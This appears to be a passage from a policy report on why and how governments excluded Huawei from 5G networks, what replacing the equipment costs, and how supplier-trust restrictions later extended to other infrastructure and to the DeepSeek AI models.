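Britain classed Huawei as what the European Union (EU) calls a high-risk supplier, a company whose products a government restricts, whatever their technical quality, because a foreign state might influence the company. On 28 January 2020, Britain decided to keep such suppliers out of the core of 5G networks and away from nuclear sites and military bases. In the access network, each operator could use them for up to 35 percent of its base stations and up to 35 percent of its traffic. Operators had three years to comply.

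The NCSC rejected the Australian argument about the core. In its view, a core function that moves to a computer beside a base station is still a core function, and the operator can buy that computer from another supplier. The NCSC also knew Huawei's products well from its evaluation centre. It presented the cap as a compromise, because a high limit would leave Britain dependent on Huawei and a ban would leave it dependent on Ericsson and Nokia.

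The compromise was already in political trouble by March, when 38 Conservative members of parliament voted to remove Huawei by the end of 2022. They lost but cut the government's majority from about 80 to 24.

In May 2020 the United States changed its rules to require foreign factories to get an American licence before using American tools to make chips that Huawei had designed. TSMC, which made Huawei's best chips, used such tools. Because Huawei would have to redesign its products, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) could no longer vouch for their security. On 14 July the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Operators could keep Huawei equipment in older mobile networks.

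President Trump claimed credit that day for persuading countries to drop Huawei, while a British minister insisted that the decision followed a technical assessment. Both accounts can be true, because American policy had caused the technical problem. The long deadline suggests that the British government was more worried about future equipment than about any immediate danger from equipment already installed, though replacing thousands of base stations takes time anyway.

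### Germany, Spain and Hungary

Germany took about six years to get from the first public arguments to an agreement. In late 2018, the head of its cybersecurity agency said that a ban would need evidence and that he had none. A 2021 law required makers of critical parts to declare themselves trustworthy and let the interior ministry forbid parts from any maker that was not. The ministry could count foreign government control against a company. It did not use this power to ban Huawei, whose equipment was still in roughly 60 percent of German 5G sites in late 2024, according to The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on* (2026).

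In July 2024 Germany's interior minister, Nancy Faeser, announced contracts with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The three operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from their 5G cores by the end of 2026 and to replace the two companies' critical management software in the access network by the end of 2029, but they can keep the base stations. Faeser said this would protect Germany against sabotage and spying and reduce its dependence.

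Rühlig considers the agreement largely symbolic. That seems a little harsh, because the agreement covers the management software, which could switch off thousands of base stations at once. But the remaining Huawei hardware will still need updates and spare parts, so the agreement does much less to protect against a withdrawal of support. Germany's position has since hardened. In November 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that the country would allow no Chinese components in 6G, the next generation.

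A 2022 Spanish law lets the government classify suppliers as high-risk, but by the end of 2025 the government had not publicly applied it to Huawei. The government also bought Huawei systems to store recordings from court-approved wiretaps. When two leading Republicans in the US Congress asked in July 2025 for a review of intelligence sharing with Spain, the Spanish government replied that the systems were secure. A month later it cancelled a €10 million purchase of Huawei equipment for its research network, citing strategic autonomy, so Spanish policy is less settled than the absence of a ban suggests.

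Hungary welcomed Huawei openly. Péter Szijjártó, then foreign minister, announced in Shanghai in November 2019 that the company would help build the country's 5G network. He said he had seen no evidence that it was a threat. Huawei already had a large supply centre in Hungary, and the government was trying to attract other Chinese investors.

### How trust became a legal criterion

Security rules for equipment traditionally focus on how well it is built, but in December 2018 the Czech cybersecurity agency warned against Huawei and ZTE because of China's legal and political system. In May 2019 the Czech government invited officials from 32 countries, but not China, to a conference. The resulting Prague Proposals advised buyers to consider the risk that a foreign government might influence a supplier. They listed signs of this risk, including the country's "model of governance" and a lack of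 agreements on security or data protection. The proposals were not binding and did not mention Huawei.

The EU turned these ideas into criteria. In October 2019 its members published a joint risk assessment that rated the core as critical and the access network one step lower, as high. It said a supplier's risk depended on four main things:

- how likely a foreign government is to interfere, judging by its ties to the company, its laws and the checks on its power;
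- who owns the company;
- whether the company can guarantee supply;
- how good its products and security practices are.

The EU published its 5G toolbox on 29 January 2020, a day after Britain's first decision. It asked governments to assess each supplier against these criteria, restrict the high-risk ones and exclude them from key parts of the network where necessary. It also asked operators to use more than one supplier. The toolbox, too, named no company and had no legal force.

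In June 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, called national decisions to restrict or exclude Huawei and ZTE "justified and compliant with the 5G Toolbox". At that point ten member states had imposed restrictions and three were preparing laws, according to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. According to The Next Web, 11 of the 27 member states had acted by February 2024 and 13 by January 2026. These counts are only a rough guide because a partial restriction counts the same as a full ban and, as the Commission noted, some governments had made their decisions confidentially.

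On 20 January 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would require the removal of high-risk suppliers from mobile networks and allow restrictions in 18 critical sectors (European Parliament, *Cybersecurity Act 2*). "It didn't work on a voluntary basis," she said (De La Feld, 2026). The Commission or a group of at least three member states could request a joint risk assessment. Operators would have at most 36 months to remove the parts from the date the EU published its list of high-risk suppliers (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026).

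The proposal originally assessed whether whole countries could be trusted. According to CMS's *Strengthening EU cyber resilience*, the Commission could flag countries that posed systemic non-technical risks. A European Commission official said at a briefing that the EU would first list high-risk countries and then some of their companies in strategic sectors. The assessment would thus have started with a company's nationality, which was one of several considerations under the toolbox.

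On 4 May 2026, while the proposal was going through the legislature, the Commission repeated its advice. A spokesperson said it had recommended that member states exclude Huawei and ZTE from operators' "connectivity infrastructure" (Landauro, 2026, *EU recommends member states to not use Huwaei, ZTE in connectivity infrastructure*, Reuters). The Next Web points out that this phrase covers more than 5G. The Commission has indicated that the proposed binding rules would eventually also cover fixed lines, undersea cables and satellites. Each government can still refuse to follow the recommendation.

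Many governments were uneasy about the proposal. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress report of 22 May from the body that represents member states, describes reservations about how the EU would identify high-risk suppliers. Several governments also asked the Council's lawyers whether the proposal had the right legal basis. The Commission had based it on the EU's power to regulate the single market. But under the EU treaties, each member state is responsible for its own national security, and excluding a supplier because of its home country's government looks very much like a national security decision.

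In late November 2026 the member states dropped the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese trade retaliation, according to a Politico report summarised by Le Monde Informatique. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) notes that the power could technically have applied to any country outside the EU, although most people took it to be about China. Fear of retaliation is a plausible motive, since Beijing had threatened countermeasures in the spring. But it may not be the only one, because governments had been questioning the proposal's legal basis and their own role in it since at least May.

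Huawei gains little from the change, because the draft still allows restrictions on individual suppliers and the Commission has already judged Huawei and ZTE risky. Less well-known Chinese companies gain more, because the EU would have to make a case against each one. The European Parliament may be taking the same approach. A draft report from its industry committee would target individual makers of solar inverters instead of their countries of origin, according to pv magazine's *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026).

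None of this is law yet. A provisional timetable from April scheduled the industry committee's vote for January 2027 and the full Parliament's for March (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*). Parliament and the member states must then agree on one text. If the EU published its list in early 2028, operators would have until early 2031 to finish, more than a decade after the toolbox.

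### Why similar countries decided differently

The usual explanations for governments' decisions on Huawei are alliance with the United States, the amount of Huawei equipment already in place, the price of that equipment, and trade with China. The table compares six countries on three of these factors. The trade shares are approximate.

| Country | Tie to the United States at the time | Huawei in existing networks | Goods exports going to China, 2019 | Decision |
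|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Ally and Five Eyes member | Some | More than a third | Excluded, 2018 |
| Britain | Ally and Five Eyes member | A lot | 6% | Excluded, 2020 |
| Sweden | Partner without a defence treaty | Some | 5% | Excluded, 2020 |
| Germany | Ally | A lot | 7% | Partly restricted, 2024 |
| Spain | Ally | A lot | 2% | No public ban |
| Hungary | Ally | A lot | Under 2% | Welcomed, 2019 |

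All five members of the Five Eyes, a group of English-speaking countries that share intelligence, have kept Huawei out of 5G. New Zealand's intelligence agency blocked an operator's plan to use it in November 2018, and Canada announced a ban in May 2022. NATO membership is a much weaker guide to governments' decisions, since Germany, Spain and Hungary all belong to it. The Five Eyes pattern is consistent with both security concerns and American pressure, because these countries had more secrets to lose and received more American intelligence, but also had more to fear from displeasing the United States.

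Countries that relied more on exports to China were not consistently less likely to ban Huawei. Australia sent a far larger share of its exports to China than any of the others and banned Huawei first, while Spain and Hungary sold very little there and imposed no ban. The risk of retaliation probably matters more when China can hurt a country without much harm to itself. China could not easily replace Australian iron ore, and it kept buying ore even after it put heavy tariffs on Australian wine and barley in 2020, in a wider dispute that included the Huawei ban. But it can buy cars from many countries, and in December 2019 the Chinese ambassador in Berlin mentioned German cars when he warned of "consequences" if Germany excluded Huawei. For Hungary, Chinese investment mattered more than exports.

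Sweden faced retaliation from China after it banned new Huawei equipment from its 5G networks in October 2020, on the advice of its armed forces and security service. The Next Web reports that Ericsson's revenue in China fell by 46 percent the following year and never recovered.

China can also retaliate against individuals. It detained two Canadians in December 2018, days after Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request. Canada did not announce its ban until eight months after China released them. Nobody can prove that the detentions caused the delay, but they would have given Canada a strong reason to wait.

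The amount of Huawei equipment already in a country's networks explains the deadlines governments set better than it explains their decisions about Huawei. Britain and Germany both had a great deal of Huawei equipment and chose differently, but both gave operators years to remove or replace it. The first 5G networks also relied on existing 4G equipment, and combining two suppliers' products was difficult, so an operator that had bought Huawei for 4G had a reason to stay with it. Roxana Radu and Cedric Amon discuss this in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, where they describe 5G policy as a contest between path dependence (the influence of earlier choices) and assessments of risk.

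Price cannot explain much of the variation in European governments' decisions, because operators across Europe could buy from the same companies on broadly similar terms. Price matters far more in poorer countries, where Huawei's equipment often came with loans from Chinese state banks and where rejecting Huawei might have meant getting a network later or not at all.

Some governments also tried hard to avoid choosing. Alanna Krolikowski and Todd Hall compared Japan, Britain and Germany in the *Japanese Journal of Political Science* and called their policies "non-decision decisions". Japan, for example, issued purchasing guidelines in December 2018 that kept Huawei out of government contracts without naming it. Such measures let a government satisfy Washington while giving Beijing less to retaliate against. The EU's retreat from naming countries works the same way.

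Six countries are too few to separate the effects of these influences, especially since several of them pushed Britain toward the same decision. But no single cause explains the decisions of all six countries.

### Huawei's case, and the mixture of motives

Huawei says that its employees own it, that it has never spied for China, and that no government has published proof that it did. In 2019 its chairman offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with governments, but these would have given little protection if Beijing could order Huawei to break them. That same year its founder, Ren Zhengfei, offered to license all of Huawei's 5G technology to a Western company, which could then change the code as it liked. This was the more serious offer, because an independent company could have maintained the equipment without Huawei, but no Western company accepted it.

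The public evidence against Huawei is thin. In 2021 Bloomberg, citing former officials, reported that Australian intelligence had found malicious code in a Huawei software update in 2012. Huawei denied it, and the Australian government has published nothing that would confirm or refute the report. The best-documented spying involving Huawei was against the company. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed in 2014 that the US National Security Agency had broken into its servers.

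China's government objects mainly to judging suppliers by their nationality. When the Commission presented its proposal, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that Chinese companies had obeyed European law and had never endangered Europe's security, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of Cybersecurity Act already drawing criticism from China and Huawei*. Xinhua's *China's int'l trade promotion body voices opposition to EU's cybersecurity act revision* (2026) reports that in May a state trade body opposed using "non-technical risk" to exclude companies from particular countries. NTD, a broadcaster strongly hostile to the Communist Party, reports in *EU Cybersecurity Reform Marks Strategic Shift in Approach to Chinese Technology* that Beijing also asked the EU to delete the section on risky countries and warned that it might investigate European firms. If Politico's report is right, Beijing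 has got much of what it asked for on risky countries.

The objection has some force, because a rule about nationality punishes a company for something it cannot change. But Australia was worried about the Chinese state's power over the company, which no technical test can measure. China is also poorly placed to argue for equal treatment, since its own operators have given Ericsson and Nokia only small shares of their recent 5G contracts.

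Security seems to have mattered most in Australia, which had a detailed technical argument and acted against its own commercial interest. In the United States, the security concern was older than the trade war, but Trump undermined it by treating Huawei as something to bargain with. In December 2018 he said he might intervene in Meng's case if that helped him get a trade deal, and in May 2019 he suggested including Huawei in one. A government that considered the company a grave threat would be unlikely to make such offers. The United States also pressured Germany directly. In March 2019 the American ambassador in Berlin wrote to the German government that the United States might share less intelligence if Germany allowed Huawei in 5G.

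Britain is the hardest case to judge. Vince Cable, a former business secretary, later said that Britain banned Huawei because the Americans told it to, and that the security services had repeatedly reassured ministers about the risk. But he had left the government in 2015, so he was not describing what ministers heard in 2020. Britain gave up its compromise between January and July 2020 because of the American chip rules, and probably would not have done so as quickly without them.

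Governments may have excluded Huawei partly to help their own manufacturers, but this is hard to show. The United States has no large maker of base stations to protect. In February 2020 William Barr, then attorney general, proposed that America and its allies buy a controlling stake in Nokia or Ericsson, but the White House soon distanced itself from the idea. Both companies are based in the EU, and excluding Huawei gives them customers. Yet European operators have opposed compulsory removal of Huawei's equipment. *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that the heads of 17 operators warned in October 2026 that removal could use up the money they needed for 5G and 6G. Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, also lobbied the Swedish trade minister against the ban on Huawei,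 because he expected to lose more in China than he could gain in Sweden.

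## What did excluding Huawei cost, and what did it achieve?

Ekholm was right to worry about Ericsson's business in China. In summer 2021, nine months after Sweden's ban, China Mobile gave Ericsson about 2 percent of a large 5G order, down from about 11 percent of an order the year before. Nokia, whose home country had not banned Huawei, got about 4 percent after getting none of the earlier order. This suggests Beijing was punishing Sweden in particular, although Nokia had also improved its equipment between the two orders. But Ericsson's total sales held steady at about 232 billion kronor because it sold more elsewhere.

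Other threats led to less retaliation. Rühlig calls the American threat to share less intelligence with Germany an empty one. China has not visibly punished German carmakers over Huawei, but its threat to do so may still have worked, because Germany let operators keep Huawei's base stations.

### Replacing the equipment

The United States has the most detailed accounts of what removal costs, because its government reimburses small operators, many of them rural. In 2020 operators told the regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), that replacing their Huawei and ZTE equipment would cost about $1.8 billion, and Congress provided $1.9 billion. The FCC later approved estimates totaling $4.98 billion, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Congress funded the remaining $3.08 billion only in December 2024, by letting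 the FCC borrow it.

By mid-June 2026 operators had certified 53 of 126 projects as finished, up from 13 in December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most had a deadline of 8 May, and the FCC gave extensions to most of those that missed it. About 35 percent of the operators still reporting had trouble getting new equipment, and smaller numbers had problems with labor, permits or weather. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, or 30 percent of the estimates, so the final bill is still unknown. The FCC has already repaid the loan with proceeds from a $3.57 billion auction of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026).

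On the day of Britain's ban, the government estimated that excluding Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and cause a delay of two to three years, according to the House of Commons' *UK Telecommunications* (2020). The January cap accounted for up to £1 billion and one year of that. The ban on new purchases would add as much as £500 million and another year, and removing the old equipment would cost hundreds of millions more. Warman (2020), in *Telecommunications*, a minister's written answer, specified that the £2 billion meant additional costs to operators, so it left out whatever customers lost by waiting.

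ITPro's *Vodafone, BT* reports that Vodafone put its own cost at "single figure billions" of pounds, and that Vodafone and BT both warned of blackouts if they had to remove the equipment in less than five years. BT forecast a cost of £500 million. City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m* reports that BT's security chief later gave the same figure as the actual cost, but the work was unfinished, so he may have been quoting the budget.

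BT missed the deadline for its core network because of its old 2G and 3G services, according to ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*. By March 2026 it had removed Huawei from its 5G access network, well before the 2027 deadline, according to The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). There were no national blackouts, though the government had given operators the time they asked for. It is harder to check whether excluding Huawei delayed 5G, because nobody knows how fast operators would have built their networks with its equipment. In 2023 the government announced that basic 5G already reached most of the population, years ahead of its 2027 target.

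### The dispute over Europe's bill

GSMA Intelligence's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (July 2026) gives the highest estimate for European telecommunications, putting the cost of replacing Chinese equipment across the EU at €30 billion to €40 billion. GSMA Intelligence is the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, and seven operator groups that would have to pay for the replacement, including Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Orange, commissioned the study, according to Mediasat's *Відмова від Huawei обійдеться операторам ЄС утричі дорожче, ніж рахував Брюссель* (2026). The European Commission estimated the cost at €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years, or about €10 billion to €13 billion in total.

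Headlines that put the industry's figure at three times the official one compared estimates with different scopes. The Commission counted only mobile networks, while GSMA Intelligence also counted fixed lines and the links between sites. For mobile networks alone, the industry's figure is €16 billion to €22 billion, roughly 60 to 70 percent above the Commission's. That is €30 to €42 per mobile connection, according to ICT Business, or about a euro a month over three years.

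Much of the remaining difference may come from equipment that operators would soon have replaced anyway. If a base station lasts ten years and a new rule forces its owner to remove it after seven, the rule wastes three tenths of its value, but GSMA Intelligence counts the full price of the replacement. Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, director of the think tank ECIPE, made this objection and thought that correcting for it might bring GSMA Intelligence's estimate close to the Commission's, according to Gazeta Prawna's *Koszt usunięcia Huawei i ZTE z sieci 5G w UE*. The objection gets stronger the longer the EU takes to act, because equipment from the first years of 5G will be about ten years old by 2031.

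Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that sells research to the telecommunications industry and has long argued against Chinese suppliers, estimates that replacing Chinese equipment in Germany's base stations would cost about €2.5 billion. Telepolis' *Miliardy na wymianę chińskiego sprzętu. Operatorzy i analitycy spierają się o koszty* reports the consultancy's claim that about 70 5G networks in the EU already use no Chinese equipment. Its best example is Denmark, where two operators had built their 4G networks with Huawei but, according to Strand Consult, changed suppliers when they upgraded to 5G, without higher costs or delays. In 2019, GSMA forecast a European bill of €55 billion and Strand Consult forecast about $3.5 billion, so neither side's figures should be treated as conclusive.

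A study by KPMG and the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which represents Chinese companies, gives a still larger estimate of €367.8 billion over five years. That total covers 18 sectors, and only €146.2 billion of it is direct losses (Gao, 2026, *EU Plan to Replace Chinese Technology May Cost USD433 Billion, Report Says*), so it is a poor guide to the cost of replacing Huawei in phone networks.

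Operators also lose bargaining power when a large supplier leaves. GSMA Intelligence expects mobile equipment to cost 24 percent more, or 42 percent more if the biggest remaining supplier wins all the orders. Relying on fewer suppliers increases security risk too. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software left millions of customers of the British operator O2 without mobile data for most of a day.

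### Salt Typhoon and the benefit to security

Nobody can count the attacks that excluding Huawei prevented. Countries that kept Huawei have not publicly reported a shutdown ordered by Beijing, but this is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a shutdown were 1 percent a year, there would still be a 93 percent chance of seeing none in seven years. A shutdown would also be most likely in a war or serious crisis, and successful spying might never be discovered.

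Whether excluding Huawei is worth the cost depends mostly on the probability of a shutdown, which intelligence agencies can only guess. If Britain's ban cost £2 billion and removed a 1 percent yearly risk of a shutdown for ten years, a shutdown would have to do more than about £21 billion of damage to justify the ban. The British economy produces that much in two and a half days. If the risk were 0.1 percent a year, the damage would have to be about £200 billion.

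Excluding Huawei does not stop hackers from breaking in through other suppliers' equipment. In late 2024 the White House said that Salt Typhoon, a group that American officials tie to Chinese intelligence, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The hackers collected records of who had called whom, listened to some politicians' calls and reached systems that handle court-approved wiretaps. The victims included AT&T and Verizon, which used almost no Huawei equipment. The hackers relied largely on stolen passwords and known flaws in routers, including Cisco's. In one case, one administrator's account controlled more than 100,000 routers. Prompt updates and stricter logins would have done more to stop the hackers than choosing a different supplier of base stations.

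Supporters of exclusion reply that a supplier's access is harder to end than a hacker's. A network operator can lock hackers out once it finds the flaw they used, but it can end a supplier's access only by replacing the equipment, which has taken BT years.

This reply is more convincing about sabotage and withdrawal of support than about spying. If China can already read American call records without Huawei's help, excluding Huawei denies it little information. But Salt Typhoon shows that China wants access to foreign phone networks, which makes it more plausible that Beijing would use a supplier if it could.

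A ban limited to 5G also leaves Huawei's other equipment in place. In July 2025 an attack through a Huawei router knocked out mobile service in Luxembourg for more than three hours, according to Paperjam's coverage of the GSMA study. No public evidence suggests that Huawei was involved, so the attack probably exploited an ordinary flaw of the kind Britain's inspectors kept finding.

### The "5G race" after 2019

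Some American officials had a larger reason than network security for wanting to stop Huawei. They believed that the country that led in 5G would lead the next economy. In *The 5G Ecosystem*, an April 2019 report for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, Medin and Louie (2019) wrote that the leader stood to gain "hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue over the next decade". They based their argument on earlier generations of mobile networks. American operators built fast 4G networks early, customers bought better phones, and companies such as Apple and Netflix developed services that then spread abroad. Medin and Louie thought China was on course to repeat this with 5G. They also expected 5G to give armed forces a shared, real-time picture of the battlefield, and perhaps to help with hypersonic missiles and defences against them.

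Their own history gives reasons for doubt. By their account, Europe led in 2G, Japan in 3G and the United States in 4G, so no leader kept its position for two generations. They also mention that Finland had a comprehensive 4G network before the United States, yet it did not come to dominate internet services. Apple, Google and Amazon were already large companies when 4G arrived.

In February 2020, *Attorney General William Barr's Keynote Address* cited an estimate that an industrial internet running on 5G could create $23 trillion in opportunities by 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's annual output at the time. Barr said the next five years would determine who dominated 5G. If China won, he said, its power to cut countries off would make American sanctions look weak. He said China would also collect more data from its networks and use it to build better AI, in what he called a "virtuous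 cycle".

| Forecast in 2019 or 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| China builds the first widespread 5G network | Largely right: it had over four million 5G base stations by the end of 2024 |
| Chinese suppliers gain world market share even if America excludes them | Partly right: Huawei stayed the largest, with about 30 percent of the telecommunications equipment market |
| A vast industrial internet by 2025 | Wrong on timing: most of the new uses are still rare |
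| Data from 5G gives China better AI | Not so far: American frontier models are ahead |
| 5G transforms military networks | Little public evidence; in Ukraine, Starlink satellites mattered far more |

5G has mainly brought faster mobile internet and more network capacity. Rühlig finds that remote surgery, self-driving cars and automated factories that depend on 5G are still at an early stage. The most demanding uses need a new 5G core, but most European operators connected 5G base stations to their existing 4G cores because they saw too few customers willing to pay for more advanced services. Factory owners have been just as reluctant to build private networks.

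China may have failed to gain more leverage over Europe because America and its allies acted on Barr's warning, as his defenders could argue. But their action cannot explain why there was no industrial boom in China, where nobody excluded Huawei. Chinese growth slowed from about 6 percent in 2019 to 5 percent in 2024. A property slump was partly responsible, but a technology worth trillions within five years should still have had a visible effect. The data argument failed because the leading language models learned mostly from text on the internet, and traffic from phone networks was of little use to them.

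It is too early to judge the longer-term forecast. China, South Korea and India have built more of the advanced networks and expect uses for them to emerge late in the 5G era or with 6G. A wait of decades would be normal, judging by Ding's account of electric motors.

### Huawei's recovery

Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, then recovered to 862 billion by 2024. American controls on chips caused most of the damage. Revenue from phones and other consumer products halved in 2021, partly because Huawei had sold its Honor phone brand, while sales to network operators fell by only about 7 percent. Exclusion from Western 5G networks therefore reduced Huawei's future growth but did not seriously damage its main business.

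In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which American controls were supposed to prevent. Huawei has since become China's leading designer of AI chips. The controls gave it a strong reason to replace American technology, but they may only have sped up a change that had already begun. Barr said in 2020 that China was starting to replace American semiconductors with its own.

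### How far the case applies to AI

People who made forecasts about 5G, like many who make them about AI, assumed that an early lead would keep growing. They were right that China would build the network first, but wrong to assume that having the technology would bring customers willing to pay for new uses of it. An official who predicts dominance through AI should therefore show that customers and armed forces are doing valuable things with it that rivals cannot match. Some 5G forecasters also had policy goals. Medin and Louie wanted the Pentagon to share its radio frequencies, and Barr wanted backing for Huawei's rivals, which does not make them wrong but is a reason to check their numbers.

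The disappointment over 5G does not show that AI will disappoint too. 5G carries data faster than 4G, but 4G was already fast enough for most of what people did with their phones. AI, by contrast, does some of people's work and may help build its successor. Companies from many countries also write the 5G standards together, so buyers can get much the same technology from several suppliers, which limited what any leader could gain. Frontier AI has no such common standard, although open-weight models spread some of its abilities.

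The lesson about costs is easier to apply to AI. Danish operators could change suppliers cheaply because they were buying new equipment anyway, whereas many small American operators are still removing their Huawei equipment six years after Congress told them to. A government that distrusts a foreign AI supplier will likewise pay least if it excludes the supplier before its ministries and companies have built their systems around the product, but at that stage it also knows least about the risk.

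## How did the restrictions spread to other infrastructure and to AI models?

The American government used the same argument against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky before using it against Huawei. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's software, arguing that Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence. After 2018, governments extended this reasoning to products that have much less in common with a phone network. How well it applies depends on whether the maker can still access the product after the sale, and on what the maker could do with that access.

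### Software, cranes, inverters, cars and drones

| Product | Legal instrument | Date | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky antivirus | DHS directive to federal agencies, then a Commerce Department ban on all American sales | September 2017, June 2024 | Russia could use the software to spy or install malware |
| Chinese port cranes | American executive order and Coast Guard directive | February 2024 | Someone could control the cranes remotely and disrupt ports |
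| Chinese solar inverters | Lithuanian law against remote access from hostile countries | In force May 2025 | A foreign company could switch off power plants |
| Chinese and Russian connected cars | Commerce Department rule | January 2025 | Cars could collect data on drivers and roads, or take orders from abroad |
| Foreign drones | FCC list of equipment it will not approve | December 2025 | Spying, attacks and dependence on foreign suppliers |

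The reasoning fits Kaspersky even better than Huawei. An antivirus program can read every file on a computer, sends suspicious ones to its maker and receives updates several times a day. In October 2017 The Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret files on an American intelligence contractor's home computer. Kaspersky said its program had picked up the files only as suspected malware and that the company had deleted them. When Kaspersky left the American market in September 2024, an update removed its program from many customers' computers and installed another company's, in some cases without asking. Kaspersky meant to keep its customers protected, but a hostile supplier could install harmful software the same way. Good alternatives were also easy to buy, so the ban caused users little trouble.

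The case against Chinese cranes is weaker. One Chinese company, ZPMC, made about 80 percent of the cranes that load and unload ships in American ports. Congressional investigators reported in 2024 that some of them contained cellular modems that the ports had not ordered. The modems might only let ZPMC monitor wear, and the ports' trade association said it knew of no security breach through a crane. Unlike a base station, a crane can work without a network connection. Ports can therefore remove most of the danger without replacing their cranes, though they would still need ZPMC's spare parts. The Coast Guard required security measures rather than removal.

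Inverters convert the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses, and many connect to their makers for monitoring and updates. The continental European grid can withstand the sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts of generation, the output of 600,000 home systems of 5 kilowatts each, and the largest makers have sold far more than that. In November 2024, inverters from the Chinese company Deye stopped working in some American homes because of a dispute over who had the right to sell them there. Nobody has tied the Chinese state to this, but the incident showed that a maker can switch off its products from abroad. Lithuania's law addresses this danger by cutting off remote access, but it lets owners keep the hardware.

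In August 2026 President Trump signed an emergency order on electricity equipment. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* describes it as a ban on all foreign equipment for the high-voltage grid and compares it to an order from his first term. The earlier order applied only to equipment connected to foreign adversaries, so the description of the new order may be too broad.

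A connected car has cameras, microphones and a link to its maker, so it could be used for spying or sabotage. In 2025 the Oslo transport company Ruter tested a bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and found that Yutong had remote access to its battery and power controls and could in theory stop it. The American rule excluding Chinese suppliers applies to software from the 2027 model year and to hardware from 2030. Hardly anyone in the United States owned a Chinese car, partly because of a 100 percent tariff, so the government excluded the suppliers before drivers depended on them. The tariff also shows that Washington wanted to protect its carmakers, regardless of any concern about spying.

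The American government moved furthest from the original argument with drones. Flight data and video from the Chinese maker DJI could be useful to Chinese intelligence, although an operator can keep many drones offline. But the FCC stopped approving new models from every foreign country, including allies that nobody suspects of sabotage, though it has since exempted some. The government also argued that the United States needs its own drone industry, which is a reasonable military aim but has little to do with what a supplier might hide in a product. The FCC has done something similar with advanced robots. Intel has asked for an exception because some machines in its chip factories have no proven American alternative and would take years to replace, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

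### The American order against DeepSeek

On 20 October 2026 DHS published a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that it had ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the order to 26 June. But according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order, which DHS printed with the notice, gives an original release date of 24 July. The law firm Wiley also gives the July date in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

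The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of the Kaspersky directive, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, made up of officials from several agencies. Anyone inside or outside the government can refer a supplier to the council, which considers both public and secret information, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The council sends its recommendation to the supplier without publishing it, and gives the supplier 30 days to respond. Three officials can then act on the recommendation independently: the secretary of homeland security for civilian agencies, the secretary of defence for the armed forces, and the director of national intelligence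 for the intelligence agencies. The supplier can appeal to a federal court within 60 days of learning of an order.

This procedure can also be used against suppliers that are not Chinese. The first order, in September 2025, was against the Swiss software company Acronis. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Pentagon has since used the act against Anthropic, an American company.

The DeepSeek order covers civilian departments such as the Treasury, State and Justice. It exempts these departments' national security systems and the systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence, but only because the Pentagon and the intelligence director are responsible for those systems. Both have issued their own orders against DeepSeek without giving reasons (Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI*, 2026). Congress had already barred DeepSeek from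 intelligence systems in the defence act for 2026, with some exceptions (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*).

Oddly, only the civilian order, which applies to the least secret systems, also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An agency must therefore remove an American company's product if the company built it on a DeepSeek model. Contractors have to make a reasonable inquiry, including among their subcontractors, and report anything they find within three business days. That may be difficult, because in January 2025 DeepSeek trained versions of Llama, an American open-weight model from Meta, on the answers of its own R1 model, and a contractor using one of these might not know that DeepSeek was involved. It is also debatable whether the order's wording covers products built on these versions.

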